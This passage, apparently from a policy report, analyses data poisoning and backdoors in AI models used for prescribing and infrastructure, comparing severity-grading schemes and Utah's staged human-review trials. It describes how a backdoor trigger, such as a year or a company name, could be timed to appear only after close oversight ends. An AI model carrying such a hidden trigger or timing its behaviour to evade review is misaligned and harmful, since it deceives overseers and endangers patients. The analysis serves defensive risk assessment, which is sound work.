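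The chairs call this a security risk and recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The argument for treating these models differently from American ones depends on who might plant a fault and whether American authorities could investigate. Wide use is not evidence that a model is poisoned, and a fault in an American base model with as many users would spread just as widely.

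The report's warning that removing the models later would take years is more relevant to severity, because it concerns reversibility. If a company such as OpenAI found that a model on its own servers was poisoned, it could replace the model for all its customers at once. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so each company that uses one has to learn of the problem, find every product that contains the model and test a replacement. However, a company that holds its own copy can keep using a version it has tested, while a supplier can change a hosted model without telling anyone.

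Sharing can also shorten the time to detection. Suppose that each company using a model has an independent 5% chance per month of noticing a fault. With one company, the chance that somebody notices within a month is 5%. With 50 companies it is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

or about 92%, provided that whoever notices tells the others. This works for a fault that all 50 can see. If the trigger is the name of one company, as in the coding experiment by Hu and colleagues, the other 49 will never encounter it and the chance is back to 5%. Wide use is therefore some protection against general faults but very little against a targeted backdoor.

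### Official grades of severity

Some official schemes grade an AI system by its setting before anything has gone wrong, while others grade an event by the harm it caused. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 does the former. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, says an assessor uses the application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use to assign one of five risk levels (low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious).

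Two of these three factors cover the stakes of the task and the number of users. The third, intelligence, is only a rough measure of the power to act, because a brilliant model that only gives advice may be less dangerous than a simple one that releases drugs. The factors leave out human checking, time to detection and the number of products that share a model. TC260 has since replaced this edition with Framework 3.0, which has one appendix on grading risks and another on managing the risks of agents.

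The EU AI Act also grades systems in advance. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) describes four levels, unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, each with its own requirements. High-risk uses include safety components of power and water supply, software that prioritises emergency calls, decisions about jobs and public benefits, and many medical devices. The level depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. Prescribing software would probably count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that happens to answer a question about a dose probably would not, even if it has far more users. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

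The Act sets a single threshold for events, the serious incident, while the OECD defines several levels. The level below an incident is a hazard, an event or situation that could plausibly lead to harm. An incident is serious if it involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD also defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

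The table applies these schemes to the false dose of heart medicine.

| What happens | OECD's terms | EU AI Act | China's Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester finds the false dose in a public chatbot before anyone takes it | Hazard, possibly a serious one | Not a serious incident | A level based on the chatbot's use, intelligence and scale |
| A user of the chatbot falls ill and soon recovers | Incident | Probably not a serious incident | The same level |
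| A user of the chatbot dies | Serious incident | Serious incident | The same level |
| Prescribing software gives the dose across a hospital group and several patients die | Serious incident, or a disaster if the community cannot cope | Serious incident, in a system that is probably high-risk | Perhaps a higher level because of the medical setting, unless the smaller scale outweighs it |

Severity grades assigned before any harm occurs are more useful for deciding how many safeguards a product needs, but they do not account for what actually happens, such as an attacker getting lucky or a nurse catching the error. Grades assigned afterwards describe the damage accurately but are a poor guide to what could have happened. For example, a dormant backdoor in a hospital's prescribing software would count only as a hazard until it caused a death.

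A Chinese guide for AI assistants grades the strength of a product's defences. Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, published it in June 2026 with a government research institute and other organisations. Its levels run from L1, for basic protection, to L5, for products that can resist persistent and sophisticated attackers. Buyers are supposed to match the level to the risk of their setting. The guide also sets rules for particular fields. For example, a human must review operations that involve money, and an assistant's medical advice must not replace a licensed doctor.

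The guide's publishers have a commercial interest in it, since they recommend giving assistants a trustworthy source of knowledge to prevent polluted data and offer Xinhua's own news archive as an example. The rules on human review are still sensible, although they contrast with what Utah is now trying.

### Utah loosens the checks in stages

In October 2026 the American state of Utah began a one-year trial in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients send photographs of their faces and answer medical questions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the trial reduces human checking in three stages:

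1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample of prescriptions each week.

In the first stage, a doctor can prevent a wrong prescription. From the second stage onwards, the patient may already be using the cream when the doctor sees the mistake, so the review only helps to detect it sooner.

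Other trials in Utah follow a similar pattern. The company Doctronic renews prescriptions, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions by another company, Legion, and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the checks shrink to a random monthly sample.

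Nolla says that doctors agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. A rate of 96% would not meet Legion's targets, but choosing a first treatment leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than renewing an old one. An agreement rate also counts a trivial difference of opinion the same as a dangerous mistake, so Legion could pass its first stage with four disagreements even if one concerned a drug that would have killed the patient.

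There is no sign that anybody has poisoned these systems, but the stages make it possible to estimate what such checks would catch. If a fault affects a share r of prescriptions at random, the chance that it appears at least once among n reviewed prescriptions is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If each patient receives one prescription, doctors have about a 63% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of prescriptions among Nolla's first 100 patients, and an over 99% chance among the next 500. For a fault in 0.1% of prescriptions, the chances fall to about 10% and 39%. Once doctors review only a tenth of prescriptions, as in Doctronic's trial, an average of ten faulty ones will go out before a doctor sees the first. These figures all assume that the doctor recognises the fault.

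A system with a backdoor could pass every one of Utah's stages. Laboratory researchers have already trained a model to change its behaviour when the prompt gives a different year. An attacker who had read about the stages could choose a trigger that would appear only after the close checks had ended. Good results in the first two stages are therefore evidence that the system usually works, but hardly any evidence that it has no backdoor.

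The limits on what Nolla's system can prescribe are better protection. The company says the system can only choose from treatments approved in advance. The trial covers creams and other topical treatments, not tablets, and *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor. A poisoned version could pick the wrong treatment from the list, but it could not order a tenfold overdose of a heart medicine. These limits work even when nobody suspects an attack, as long as they are in separate software that the poisoned model cannot change.

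Nolla's contract with the state, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires checks on the integrity of software and information. These could reveal tampering with the finished system but not poison that was in the model from the start. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm, so an injured patient could seek compensation. Nolla must also disclose any sponsorship behind a product it advertises, but that rule doesn't cover an outsider who secretly biases the model towards one brand.

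In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic's trial. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by Sunil, says that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He is not necessarily against AI prescribing but wants it held to standards as strict as those for doctors.

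A badly trained doctor harms only their own patients, and colleagues with other training may notice. But every copy of a prescribing model has the same weights, so a hidden fault from poisoning would put all its patients at risk at once. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the state's newest trials could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. If Utah extends this to riskier drugs, it will remove one of the main safeguards just as faults become more dangerous. A fault that now means the wrong acne cream could then put someone in hospital.
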